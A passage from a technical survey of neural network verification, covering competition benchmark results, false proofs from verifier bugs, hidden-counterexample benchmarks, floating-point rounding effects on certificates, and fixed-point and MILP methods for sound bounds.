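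### Quick bounds and splitting

Some of these instances need very little computation. To find out how many, Konstantin Kaulen entered a deliberately minimal tool called SuperSimple. It first searches for a counterexample by gradient descent. If that fails, it computes linear bounds on the output, tightens them by adjusting the slopes of the bounding lines, and stops if they still don't prove the property. It never splits a problem into cases.

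SuperSimple refuted 1,007 properties, or 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but it proved just 544, or 27% as many. Most refutations therefore needed only a gradient search, while most proofs needed splitting, tighter bounds or more computing power. The table compares the two tools on eight benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Instances | α,β-CROWN: proved | α,β-CROWN: refuted | α,β-CROWN: undecided | SuperSimple: proved |
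|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 | 54 |
| Sentences (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 | 161 |
| Malware (MalBeWare) | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 150 | 121 | 29 | 0 | 120 |
| Digits and photographs (CORA) | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 180 | 25 | 127 | 28 | 21 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 | 0 |
| Photographs (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 | 0 |
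| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 | 0 |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Splitting made almost no difference for the malware classifiers, since SuperSimple proved all but one of the properties that α,β-CROWN did. The zeros for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet are less informative, because the designers of those benchmarks removed the instances that a simple linear bound could prove. SuperSimple also ran without a GPU and solved nothing in eight of the 24 benchmarks, where its quick bounds might have proved some properties with more computing power.

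### What makes an instance hard

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGGNet16, but left 77 properties undecided for vision transformers with about a two-thousandth as many parameters. In some of the VGGNet16 properties, only one pixel can change, which probably leaves most of the network's ReLUs fixed on or off. The vision transformers also contain functions that are not piecewise linear.

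A program called ReluSplitter tests the effect of undecided ReLUs more directly. It rewrites a network so that more of its ReLUs are undecided but its output is the same for every input. One way to do this is to start with a ReLU whose pre-activation z lies between 1 and 3. This unit is always on and outputs z. But z also equals

2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z),

and both of these ReLUs are undecided. At z = 2 their triangle relaxations allow any result between 1.5 and 2.5, so the lower bound on f can fall although the true minimum f* is the same. In a benchmark containing both original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN proved 96 properties and SuperSimple 28.

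Bunel and colleagues varied other factors one at a time. They trained small networks to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, starting from a design with 10 inputs and four layers of 25 ReLUs. All the methods took longer with more inputs and with wider layers. Properties that were true or false by a large margin were easy to decide, while those with a margin close to zero were much harder. No method solved more than half of the 27 problems. However, each change of design required training a new network, so the function the network computed changed along with its size.

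The evidence on depth is less direct. When Bunel and colleagues shrank the input set, recomputing all the ReLU ranges improved the lower bound more for an aircraft network with six hidden layers than for the shallower vehicle network. Recomputing helps a deep network more because the ranges get looser from layer to layer.

Training can also make a network easier to verify. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers that he had trained to have tight bounds, using 10,000 images for each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 properties, or 5%. The table gives the results for the four networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

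| Largest change per pixel | Network | Unaltered images classified correctly | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 6.58% |
| 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 14.33% |
| 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 1.34% |
| 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 1.32% |

Widening the network more than doubled the timeouts in one case and had no effect in the other. The larger pixel changes caused fewer timeouts, although they normally leave more ReLUs undecided. Part of the reason is that the 8/255 networks are less accurate, and an image that a network already misclassifies is its own counterexample, so it needs no search. But even among correctly classified images, the standard network's timeout rate falls from 7.9% to 2.3% with the larger changes. Kaulen tested each network on the pixel changes it was trained for, and this training apparently outweighed the effect of the larger input set.

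### Gradient search against known answers

On some benchmarks at least one tool decided every instance, so we know how many counterexamples there were. SuperSimple's gradient search found all 662 in safeNLP and all 29 in MalBeWare, but missed nine of the 47 for the aircraft networks.

SuperSimple did worse on SAT ReLU, a benchmark whose networks encode random 3SAT formulas much as the NP-hardness proofs do. Half of the 100 formulas are satisfiable, and SuperSimple produced an accepted counterexample for 34 of those 50. SobolBox, which samples inputs and has a special search mode for inputs of 0 and 1, found 49, so targeting those values helped more than following the slope, as SuperSimple does.

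These counts show how often a local search gets the sign wrong, but not by how much it overestimates the minimum. Strong and colleagues measured that error by comparing search results with exact optima, and even the best search sometimes missed by a substantial amount.

### Wrong verdicts in the competition

A tool gains 10 points for a correct verdict, loses 150 for an incorrect one, and scores zero for an undecided instance. Guessing therefore helps only if the tool is right more than 93.75% of the time. When two tools disagree, the organisers run the network on the submitted counterexample using ONNX Runtime, a standard program. If the counterexample is valid, the tools that claimed a proof lose points. Otherwise, the tool that submitted it loses points.

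In 2025 the organisers found that the same input could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another, because the machines rounded differently. They therefore published two sets of results, one that checked each counterexample exactly and one that allowed a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. The table gives the number of answers Kaulen and colleagues counted as incorrect, including refutations that lacked a counterexample.

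| Tool | Exact check | Tolerance of 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |

SobolBox declares a property true when its samples and local searches find no violation, and its developer describes these verdicts as unsound. Excluding SobolBox, the tolerance raised the error count from 7 to 58. Each of the 51 additional errors is a claimed proof that conflicts with a counterexample accepted only under the tolerance. Some of those proofs may be correct, because the tolerance also allows inputs where f is slightly above zero.

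The 2026 rules allow no tolerance on the input, but the output may fall short of a violation by up to 10⁻⁴. A counterexample that needs this allowance earns full points but doesn't count against a tool that claimed a proof. Two contradictory verdicts can therefore both earn points when f* is very close to zero.

Under these rules, Ladner and colleagues recorded 1,135 incorrect answers. Agate, a new tool, gave 955 of them. Its developer reports that a last-minute programming error made the tool write invalid counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94 and nnenum 58, mostly on safeNLP, while Vibecheck and PyRAT had none. The published total again includes missing counterexamples, so we can't tell from it how many false proofs there were.

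Numerical error caused some wrong answers in the 2017 comparison. Bunel and colleagues first used Gurobi to find any input with f ≤ 0, and on the vehicle network it sometimes returned inputs that were not counterexamples. They traced this to the large constants in the big-M encoding. The properties came from a binary search for the largest region in which the network's prediction stays the same, so some of the minima were very close to zero. When Gurobi instead minimised f and stopped only at a negative value, it decided all 500 properties correctly.

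### Hidden counterexamples

The competition's check can expose a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, addressed this weakness by training networks to have counterexamples that they chose in advance and that standard searches miss.

For each of these instances, they picked a random input x₀ with a random label, and a second point near the edge of the permitted region around x₀. They then trained the network to give the wrong label at the second point and the right label wherever a gradient search looked. They aimed for only a small margin of error at the second point, since a large one would make the point easier to find. Each round of training used the points found in up to 300 recent rounds. In tests that used only the newest points, training produced no hidden counterexamples.

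Zhou and colleagues then attacked each network with 1,000 gradient searches of 5,000 steps each, along with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. They kept only the instances where every attack failed, which left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. In all 206 cases, the failed attacks were misleading evidence that the property was true. In one of the networks, the average distance from a hidden counterexample to the nearest correctly classified point they could find was 0.00026, although each of the 25 inputs could change by up to 0.5. A box with a half-width of 0.00026 would fill about 10⁻⁸² of the permitted region, so random sampling would almost certainly miss it.

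They tested four verifiers with a limit of 100 seconds per instance, and three of them produced false proofs.

| Verifier | Networks with false proofs | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Two with average pooling | Programming error in a shared library |
| NeuralSAT | The same two | The same error |
| Marabou (2023 version) | One with tanh units and two vision transformers | Unknown |
| PyRAT | None | |

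α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both computed their bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA. An average-pooling layer replaces each small window of values with its average, and the library assumed that neighbouring windows never overlap. In these networks they did, so the bounds were wrong. When set to split on ReLUs, each tool "proved" all ten false properties of the two affected networks. The library's developers have since fixed the error. Marabou's developers suspect a fault in the way their tool interacts with Gurobi's quadratic solver, but nobody has confirmed this.

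None of the four tools gave a false proof for the fully connected ReLU networks or for the convolutional ReLU networks without pooling, which contain 137 of the hidden counterexamples. But the tools also refuted very few of these properties, so in most cases they reached no verdict in time.

The benchmark is also insensitive to small errors. To test it, Zhou and colleagues introduced errors into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. In one experiment, they made the tools discard a randomly chosen share of the cases in branch and bound without examining them. The first false proof appeared only when this share reached between 38% and 45%, depending on the network and tool. In another, they had to shrink the input set and the ranges of the ReLUs by at least 26% to get a false proof. A verifier that wrongly discarded one case in a million, or whose bounds were off by 10⁻⁷, could easily pass this benchmark.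 The benchmark is therefore much better at finding programming errors than rounding errors.

The 2026 competition included 60 instances of this kind. SuperSimple's gradient search refuted none, while α,β-CROWN refuted 45 and Vibecheck 39. α,β-CROWN's own team had proposed the benchmark, which may have helped it. NeuralSAT received eight penalties there, and α,β-CROWN received one, its only penalty in the main track.

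### Selected instances, timeouts and unchecked proofs

Success rates on these benchmarks, such as α,β-CROWN's 94%, are not estimates of how often a verifier would succeed on networks in everyday use, because the benchmark designers chose the instances for particular purposes and developers can tune their tools to each benchmark. Several designers removed properties that were too easy to prove or refute. Kaulen instead chose 60 instances from his six image classifiers to cover a wide range of running times, including 18 on which α,β-CROWN had already timed out. Other choices make the problems easier. The vision transformers have only two or three layers, and the designers of an object-detection benchmark replaced most of the original network with a much smaller one.

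A timeout shows only that one tool, with particular settings and hardware, did not finish. Bunel and colleagues found that the same factors slowed all their methods, and suggested that hard properties are hard in themselves and not just for one solver. But the methods all used branch and bound with similar relaxations, so they could share weaknesses. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* found that the best verifiers complement each other. In the 2022 competition, for example, nnenum solved many instances that the similarly successful PeregriNN did not, and vice versa. A problem that is hard for general-purpose tools can also be easy for a specialised algorithm. One of the 2026 benchmarks consists of *two-level lattice* networks, for which fast dedicated algorithms exist, yet the general-purpose tool nnenum solved only 14 of its 32 instances.

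Claimed proofs get much less scrutiny than counterexamples. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network once, but they have no comparable test for a proof. Requiring machine-checkable proofs remains a long-term goal of the competition. Only SAT ReLU and the benchmark with hidden counterexamples were built with known answers, and together they make up 160 of the 3,373 instances.

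In 2023 Marabou reported proofs of every property in the vision transformer benchmark, and no other tool found a counterexample. These results later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver. In 2026 ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. On the CIFAR-100 networks, by contrast, ACT proved 35 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 127. ACT may have a better method for transformers, but the benchmark's designers warn that the benchmark may fail to reveal unsound verifiers because they removed most instances with known counterexamples. ACT received full marks because no other tool refuted any of the 200 properties.

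## Networks as executed: rounding changes the function being verified

These verifiers prove properties of the *real-number network*, the function that the stored weights define in exact arithmetic. A phone or aircraft instead runs the *executed network*, which rounds the result of almost every operation. This rounding makes it a different function, so it can output a negative number for some permitted input even when a verifier has computed f* exactly and found it positive.

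*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows how rounding changes a single activation function. In exact arithmetic, SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x increases, but in single precision x = 15 gives 0.9375 and the slightly larger x = 15.00000286 gives 0.93749994. Rounding can also change the behavior of whole networks. Manino and colleagues translated 208 properties with known counterexamples from the verification competition into C programs, and for two of them, none of the counterexamples still worked. Rounding may be the reason, although the competition's tolerance at the time could also explain it.

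### The order of addition

An earlier example showed that the order of operations matters in single precision. It matters in double precision as well:

2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ = 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 = 1.

The number 2⁵³ + 1 needs one more binary digit than the format has, so the first calculation rounds off the 1. The second requires no rounding. Floating-point addition is therefore not *associative*, which means the result can depend on how the terms are grouped.

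A unit in a neural network may add up thousands of products, and fast programs rarely add them from left to right. Many processors keep several partial sums at once and combine them at the end. The exact sum of 2⁵³, 1, −2⁵³ and 1 is 2, but adding them from left to right gives 1. A processor that adds the first and third terms in one partial sum and the second and fourth in another gets 2.

Graphics processors divide a sum among many threads. In some operations the threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish, so the same program can give different results on two runs. Software libraries also divide the work differently depending on the dimensions of the matrices, which include the batch size, the number of inputs processed together. The output for one image can therefore depend on how many other images are processed with it. Some convolution algorithms change the intermediate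 results themselves, not just the order in which they are added. The Winograd algorithm, for example, saves multiplications by first combining inputs with one another and weights with one another, so it rounds different values.

Manino and colleagues point out that ONNX, the file format of the competition's networks, does not specify the order of arithmetic operations. An ONNX file therefore defines a single function in real arithmetic, but with rounding, the function executed can depend on the order chosen.

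### Inputs that contradict a verifier's claim

In 2020, Jia and Rinard tested whether these differences could invalidate the claims of MIPVerify, a complete verifier. They trained one network on the handwritten digits of MNIST and one on CIFAR-10. They tested 32 images from each dataset with five implementations of the convolutional layers, for a total of 320 cases. In 82 cases, they found an input that the executed network misclassified even though MIPVerify had claimed that no such input existed.

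| Implementation | MNIST (of 32) | CIFAR-10 (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

Jia and Rinard deliberately looked for images whose minimum margin was close to zero, which exist for almost any classifier, so these numbers are not error rates for ordinary images. Rounding in the solver, as well as in the network, can cause the contradictions. But the weights were the same in every row, and the number of contradictions still ranged from 8 for one GPU implementation to 32 for Winograd, so the way the network is run clearly affects the count.

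Later work, including that of Szász and colleagues, built networks whose executed behaviour differed greatly from what verifiers reported.

### What interval arithmetic encloses

A natural defence is interval arithmetic with *directed rounding*, in which the verifier rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up after each operation. Szász and colleagues proved three propositions about what the resulting interval contains.

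The interval always contains the real-number value, regardless of the order in which the verifier performs the operations. It also contains the executed value if the executed network performs the same operations in the same order, because each rounded result lies between the result rounded down and the result rounded up. But if the network's order is unknown, the verifier may use a different one, and the interval can then miss the executed value.

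The sum from before illustrates all three. Suppose the verifier computes 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right. The first addition gives the interval from 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 2, and the subtraction then gives the interval from 0 to 2. This contains both the real value, 1, and the executed value for that order, 0. If the verifier instead computes 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1, nothing needs rounding and the interval contains only the real value, 1. But a network that adds from left to right in the original order still outputs 0. The verifier could therefore prove that the output exceeds ½, which is true of the real-number network but false of the executed one.

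If the order of the additions is unknown, the verifier would ideally find the orders that give the smallest and largest results. Even if swapping the two numbers in an addition doesn't count as a new way, ten numbers can be added in 34,459,425 ways and twenty in about 8 × 10²¹. Szász and colleagues conjecture that finding such an extreme order is NP-hard.

A verifier can avoid the search by accepting a looser bound. For a sum of n terms, a standard result limits the error to about (n − 1)u times the sum of the terms' absolute values, whatever the order of addition. Here u is the largest relative error of one operation, which is 2⁻⁵³ in double precision. In the example this limit is about 4, so every order must give a result between −3 and 5. The interval now includes the executed value of 0, but the verifier can no longer prove that the output is positive.

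If the outputs of the real-number network and the executed network never differ by more than E on the permitted inputs, then a proof that f* exceeds E also proves that the executed output is always positive on those inputs. Finding an E small enough to be useful is difficult.

### A Lipschitz certificate that allows for rounding

In Jia and Rinard's experiments, the incomplete verifier CROWN proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digit images but for none of the near-boundary ones, so it made no claim about the near-boundary images that rounding could contradict. Loose bounds might therefore seem enough to protect a verifier from rounding errors. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, asked whether an even simpler method is also safe in practice.

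If a function f has *Lipschitz constant* L, its values at two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between them. Every input within ε of x₀ therefore has an output of at least f(x₀) − Lε, and if this number is positive, the property holds. In the running example, no piece has a slope steeper than 1, so L = 1. With c = 0.9, x₀ = −0.5 and ε = 0.1, f(x₀) is 0.5 and the lower bound is 0.4, while the true minimum is 0.42. For a larger network, the method computes L from the *spectral norm* of each weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. It does this once per network, and checking an image then takes milliseconds.

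#### False certificates

A certifier by James Tobler and colleagues computes with exact fractions and has a formally verified implementation, so its own arithmetic adds no error. Murray still found pairs of inputs that refute its certificates, 30 for each of three single-precision image classifiers. For each pair, the certifier had guaranteed that every input within some distance of the first input has the same label. The second input was within that distance, but the executed network gave it a different label.

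These distances were between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far below the distances of 0.141 to 0.3 normally used with the three classifiers. They rose to between 0.0004 and 0.009 in half precision, which has 11 binary digits, and fell to about 10⁻¹⁵ in double precision. Murray searched around the certified test images at the normal distances and found no false certificate.

For ordinary single-precision networks, the exact-arithmetic certificates seem reliable in practice, but only because the rounding errors happen to be small, which the certifier never checks. Murray also tested versions of the networks with weights chosen to make rounding errors about a million times larger. Their accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, and the certifier's results barely changed. This time the search found counterexamples to the certificates of 24 test images for MNIST, 204 for Fashion MNIST (pictures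 of clothing) and 370 for CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of the certified CIFAR-10 images. The true numbers may be higher because the search can miss counterexamples.

#### Bounding the error

Increasing L cannot solve the problem, because the executed network has no useful Lipschitz constant. In single precision, adding 1 to 5.9 × 10⁻⁸ gives 1, while adding it to 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ gives about 1.00000012. These outputs are about 120 times as far apart as the inputs, and the ratio is even larger for inputs that are closer together on either side of the rounding threshold. Murray therefore keeps the constant of the real-number network and bounds the rounding error separately.

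The error model describes one operation ∘ (addition, subtraction, multiplication or division) as

computed(a ∘ b) = (a ∘ b)(1 + δ) + η.

The relative error δ is at most u in magnitude, where u is 2⁻²⁴ in single precision. The term η is at most 2⁻¹⁵⁰ and matters only for products and quotients too close to zero for the format to store with full precision. For a weighted sum of n inputs, the model bounds the error by (1 + u)ⁿ − 1 times the sum of the absolute values of the products, plus a tiny amount for η. This bound holds for every order of addition, so there is no need to find the worst one. For the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, the factor (1 + u)ⁿ − 1 is about 0.00018 in single precision. In half precision it is greater than 1, so the bound exceeds the sum of the absolute values and is too loose to be useful.

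Errors also pass from layer to layer. If D bounds the error entering a layer, then αD + β bounds the error leaving it, where α is roughly the most the layer can stretch a vector and β bounds the rounding error the layer adds. For example, if the input is exact and every layer has α = 2 and β = 10⁻⁶, the bound is 10⁻⁶ after one layer, 3 × 10⁻⁶ after two and 7 × 10⁻⁶ after three. The certifier also checks at each layer that no number can become too large for the format, since the error model doesn't cover overflow.

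To certify an image x₀, it then requires

computed margin at x₀ − Lε − E₁ − E₂ > 0

for every rival label. E₁ is the largest possible difference between the computed and the real margin at x₀, and E₂ is the largest such difference anywhere within ε of x₀. Both are necessary because L applies only to the real margin. The argument goes from the computed margin at x₀ to the real one, from there to the real margin at a nearby image, and finally to the computed margin at that image. Suppose Lε = 0.4, E₁ = 0.01 and E₂ = 0.02. An image with a computed margin of 0.5 passes with 0.07 to spare. An image with a margin of 0.42 would pass the old check but fails the new one by 0.01.

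The worst-case values of E₁ and E₂ can be much larger than the real errors. Running the same network in double precision before deployment can tighten them. Double precision stores single-precision weights exactly and has a very small error bound, so comparing the two runs at x₀ gives a much tighter bound on the single-precision error there. The double-precision run also gives the actual sizes of the numbers inside the network, which tightens the bound for the surrounding images.

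#### Certificates lost

The new certifier rejected every false certificate that Murray had found. The table shows what share of test inputs it certified in single precision, compared with a certifier that ignores rounding in the network.

| Task | Ignoring rounding | Worst-case error limits | With double-precision measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
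| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| Characters, 62 classes (EMNIST) | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| Characters, 47 classes (EMNIST) | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

The loss on CIFAR-10 is large because the rounding allowance is large relative to Lε. On average, the allowance was 1.09 times Lε for CIFAR-10 but only 0.08 times Lε for the 62-class character network. Rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers passing through the network, and a CIFAR-10 image is a longer vector than a character image (29.2 against 10.6). Lε grows with the distance ε, which is smaller for CIFAR-10 (0.141 against 0.3). Network size does not explain the large loss, because the character network has the same hidden layers and loses only 1.16 percentage points.

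Width also has some effect. On the particle-physics task, increasing the width from 128 to 1,024 units per layer raised the loss from 0.42 to 5.93 percentage points with worst-case limits. With measurements instead, the loss stayed below 1.5 points. The certifier had no loss in double precision but could not certify anything in half precision.

Murray also compared the certifier with ERAN, a verifier from ETH Zürich. ERAN's GPUPoly component is a GPU version of DeepPoly that can include rounding in its bounds. This table gives the percentage of images that are both certified and correctly classified.

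| Task | Murray, ignoring rounding | Murray, single precision | GPUPoly, ignoring rounding | GPUPoly, single precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.31% | 97.09% | 96.73% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 79.08% | 49.43% | 17.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 27.52% | 41.26% | 3.00% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37% | 75.01% | 74.46% | 52.13% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25% | 70.06% | 54.54% | 0.69% |

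GPUPoly adds a rounding allowance to each product in its analysis, and these allowances compound through the layers, whereas Murray's method adds a single allowance to the final margin. Murray's method was also faster, taking 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop processor, while GPUPoly took 92 to 547 milliseconds on a data-centre GPU.

The comparison is slightly uneven. GPUPoly had the easier task, because it certified a box that fits inside Murray's ball of permitted images, and Murray configured it to allow for less rounding than a sound single-precision analysis would need. GPUPoly's own single-precision setting certified almost nothing on four of the five tasks. But all these networks were trained for Lipschitz certification, which probably favours Murray's method. The columns that ignore rounding partly correct for this advantage. They show that rounding reduced what GPUPoly could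 certify far more than what Murray's method could on every task except MNIST, where both tools lost very little.

### Rounding inside a mixed-integer program

A MILP can also account for rounding. If an exact sum s is rounded to r with an error of at most e, the encoding uses r in the next layer and adds the constraints s − e ≤ r ≤ s + e. For s between −2 and 2, a single rounding in single precision has an error of at most about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. The minimum of this program is a lower bound on the executed minimum. It may be lower than the executed minimum because the constraints allow combinations of rounding errors that never occur together. The program is therefore a relaxation even if every ReLU is encoded exactly.

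In 2024, Shifu Yang and colleagues introduced FMIPVerify, a MILP verifier that accounts for rounding in the network. According to Murray, it represents floating-point operations by intervals of real numbers, and they tested it on digit and clothing images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels, using networks about a tenth the size of those in the tables above. This kind of encoding does not cover the solver's own rounding.

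### Verifying the program itself

A verifier could reason about the exact result of every floating-point instruction instead of bounding the rounding errors. *Software verifiers* already do this for ordinary C programs. To test how well these tools work on neural networks, Manino and colleagues built NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 verification tasks written in C. The tasks range from single mathematical functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Translating a network into C fixes the order of operations, which an ONNX file leaves open.

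Of the 912 properties, 450 are meant to be true and 462 false. For functions and networks with one input, Manino and colleagues could often establish the answer by running the code on every relevant single-precision number. Only about 4.3 billion single-precision numbers exist, so trying them all gives the exact executed minimum of a one-input network. Two inputs have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations. For other tasks, the answer is known from how the networks were built.

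Of the supposedly true properties, 125 come from the neural network competition and were judged true by verifiers that analyse the real-number network. Manino and colleagues acknowledge that they had to trust these verdicts. Some of the verdicts could therefore be wrong for the C programs.

Eight software verifiers each had 15 gigabytes of memory and 15 minutes of processor time per task. On average, a tool gave a correct verdict on 11% of the tasks, a wrong one on 3%, and no verdict on the rest. About a fifth of all verdicts were therefore wrong, which is too many for a tool meant to provide certainty. The tools could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Missing definitions of functions such as tanh were one suspected cause, but supplying them made little difference.

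These results are for the 2024 versions of the tools. Most had improved a lot after an earlier edition of the benchmark appeared in 2023, so the low scores partly reflect a lack of attention to neural networks. But exact reasoning about floating-point instructions also loses the main advantage of the methods in the previous sections, which is that a ReLU network is linear once its on/off pattern is fixed. In the executed network, rounding breaks those large linear pieces into tiny steps.

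### Integer and fixed-point networks

Another option is to change the network so that its arithmetic is easier to analyse. *Quantised* networks store weights and intermediate values with only a few bits, often as *fixed-point* numbers. A fixed-point number with F fractional bits is stored as a whole number k and represents the value k/2^F. Small processors without floating-point hardware use this format because it is fast and uses few resources.

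Adding whole numbers is exact unless the total overflows, so the order of addition doesn't affect the sum. Rounding happens only at specified places. *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks* (Mistry, Saha and Biswas, 2022) describes a typical scheme. Each layer adds the products and the bias, rounds the total down to F fractional bits, and replaces any result outside the available range with the nearest limit.

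This defines the executed network precisely, but that network is still a different function from the original. The running example with c = 0.805 has a true minimum of 0.005 at x = −1. With four fractional bits, the weight −0.8 becomes −13/16, and the constant c, stored with twice as many fractional bits, becomes 206/256. At x = −1 the total is then −2/256, which rounds down to −1/16. The original network satisfies f > 0 but the fixed-point one does not, so proving a property of the original does not establish it for the fixed-point network.

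A MILP can verify the fixed-point network directly because it can express this kind of rounding exactly. It represents s rounded down as an integer variable r with r ≤ s < r + 1. If s is always a multiple of 1/16, the strict inequality is equivalent to s ≤ r + 15/16, which a MILP allows. In the example, s is −2/16 in units of the last retained digit, so r must be −1.

Mistry and colleagues solved their encoding with Gurobi and compared this approach with methods that treat each number as a string of bits. Their approach solved significantly more problems on most of their benchmarks, and it usually took about a tenth of the time on problems that both solved. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) also uses a MILP for quantised networks, to check whether a network still behaves correctly after someone flips bits in its stored parameters. Its method first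 runs a faster approximate analysis and uses the MILP only if that fails.

Quantisation also helps with near-zero minima. If every output is a multiple of 1/16, any nonzero minimum is at least 1/16 from zero, far more than a solver's usual tolerance of 10⁻⁶. Rounding inside Gurobi could still produce a false proof.

Jia and Rinard suggest a related method for networks that run on floating-point hardware. For example, if all of a layer's inputs and weights are multiples of 1/16, every exact weighted sum is a multiple of 1/256. If the computed sum is always within 1/600 of the exact one, rounding it to the nearest multiple of 1/256 recovers the exact value. This works for any library and any order of addition that keeps the error within that limit. However, the network must be trained to work with these coarser values, and Jia and Rinard note that researchers have studied such training much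 less than training for ordinary networks.

### What each guarantee assumes about the execution

All of these methods make assumptions about the software and hardware that run the network. If an assumption is false, the guarantee no longer applies, even if the proof is correct.

| Method | What the execution must do | What can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic in a fixed order | Perform the same operations in the same order and number format | Nothing that changes a rounded result |
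| Murray's certifier | Round every operation to the nearest number in the stated format, and compute each layer as ordinary weighted sums | The order of addition |
| Software verification | Follow the C program's arithmetic after compilation, with the same mathematical functions | Hardware that gives identical results |
| Fixed-point verification | Use the specified rounding and clipping, without overflow in the sums | The order of addition |

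An exact solver's result for the real-number network applies directly only to an exact implementation of that network, and Jia and Rinard knew of no deep learning library that provides one. They recommend specifying, for every verifier, which implementations its results cover.

Common software can break even the weaker assumptions. The Winograd algorithm does not compute ordinary weighted sums, so it needs a different error analysis. Murray's theory doesn't yet cover operations that hardware fuses together, or accelerators that mix number formats. It also assumes that the hardware preserves nonzero numbers very close to zero, but Murray found that TensorFlow, a widely used library, replaces them with zero in single and double precision and offers no supported way to turn this off. Murray derived larger error limits that cover this behaviour. In single precision they add only small multiples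 of about 10⁻³⁸, so almost no certificates should be lost. Unlike the main theory, this extension does not yet have a machine-checked proof.

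## Turning solver output into a checkable proof

A solver's rounded answer can supply most of what is needed to prove the sign of a minimum, though it is not a proof itself. Along with its solution, a linear programming solver returns a number called a *multiplier* for each constraint. Adding up the constraints, each weighted by its multiplier, gives a lower bound on the minimum. Anyone can redo that sum using arithmetic that accounts for rounding error. If the multipliers are slightly wrong, the bound is still valid, but usually a little lower than it could be.

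### A valid bound from inexact multipliers

Neumaier and Shcherbina (2004), in *Safe bounds in linear and mixed-integer programming*, applied this idea to the linear programs inside a MILP solver. Suppose the task is to minimise w·x subject to Ax ≥ b, where w is a list of weights and every variable also has a lower and an upper limit. The limits form a box. Choose any multipliers y ≥ 0, one per constraint. Every permitted x satisfies y·(Ax) ≥ y·b, so

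w·x = y·(Ax) + (w − Aᵀy)·x ≥ y·b + (w − Aᵀy)·x,

where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. The last term is a weighted sum of the variables, which is easy to minimise over the box: each variable with a positive weight goes to its lower limit and each one with a negative weight to its upper limit. The lower bound is therefore

y·b + the minimum of (w − Aᵀy)·x over the box.

The argument holds even if the multipliers y are not optimal. Optimal multipliers make the bound equal to the linear program's minimum, and all others give a lower value.

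Take the right half of the running example, with x between 0 and 1 and c = 0.9. The first ReLU outputs x and the second outputs 0. Write h for the output of the third, which lies between 0 and 0.5. The relaxed problem is to minimise 0.9 − x + 2h subject to h − x ≥ −0.5. With a single multiplier y, the bound is

0.9 − 0.5y + the minimum of (y − 1)x + (2 − y)h over the box.

| Multiplier y | Weight on x | Weight on h | Lower bound |
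|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (exact) | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.999 | −0.001 | 1.001 | 0.3995 |
| 1.001 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.3995 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| 0 | −1 | 2 | −0.1 |

An error of 0.001 in the multiplier lowers the bound by 0.0005. Any multiplier between 0.2 and 1.8 gives a positive bound, so the solver's multiplier could be off by 79% and still prove the sign. The left half has no constraints apart from the limits on x, so its bound of 0.1 needs no multiplier.

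Ordinary rounding in the sum could also push the computed bound above the true minimum. With directed rounding, the program rounds y·b down, computes each weight in w − Aᵀy once rounded down and once rounded up, and uses whichever value gives the smaller product. For example, with three significant digits and y = 0.999, it rounds −0.4995 down to −0.500. The bound drops from 0.3995 to 0.399, which is valid and still far above zero.

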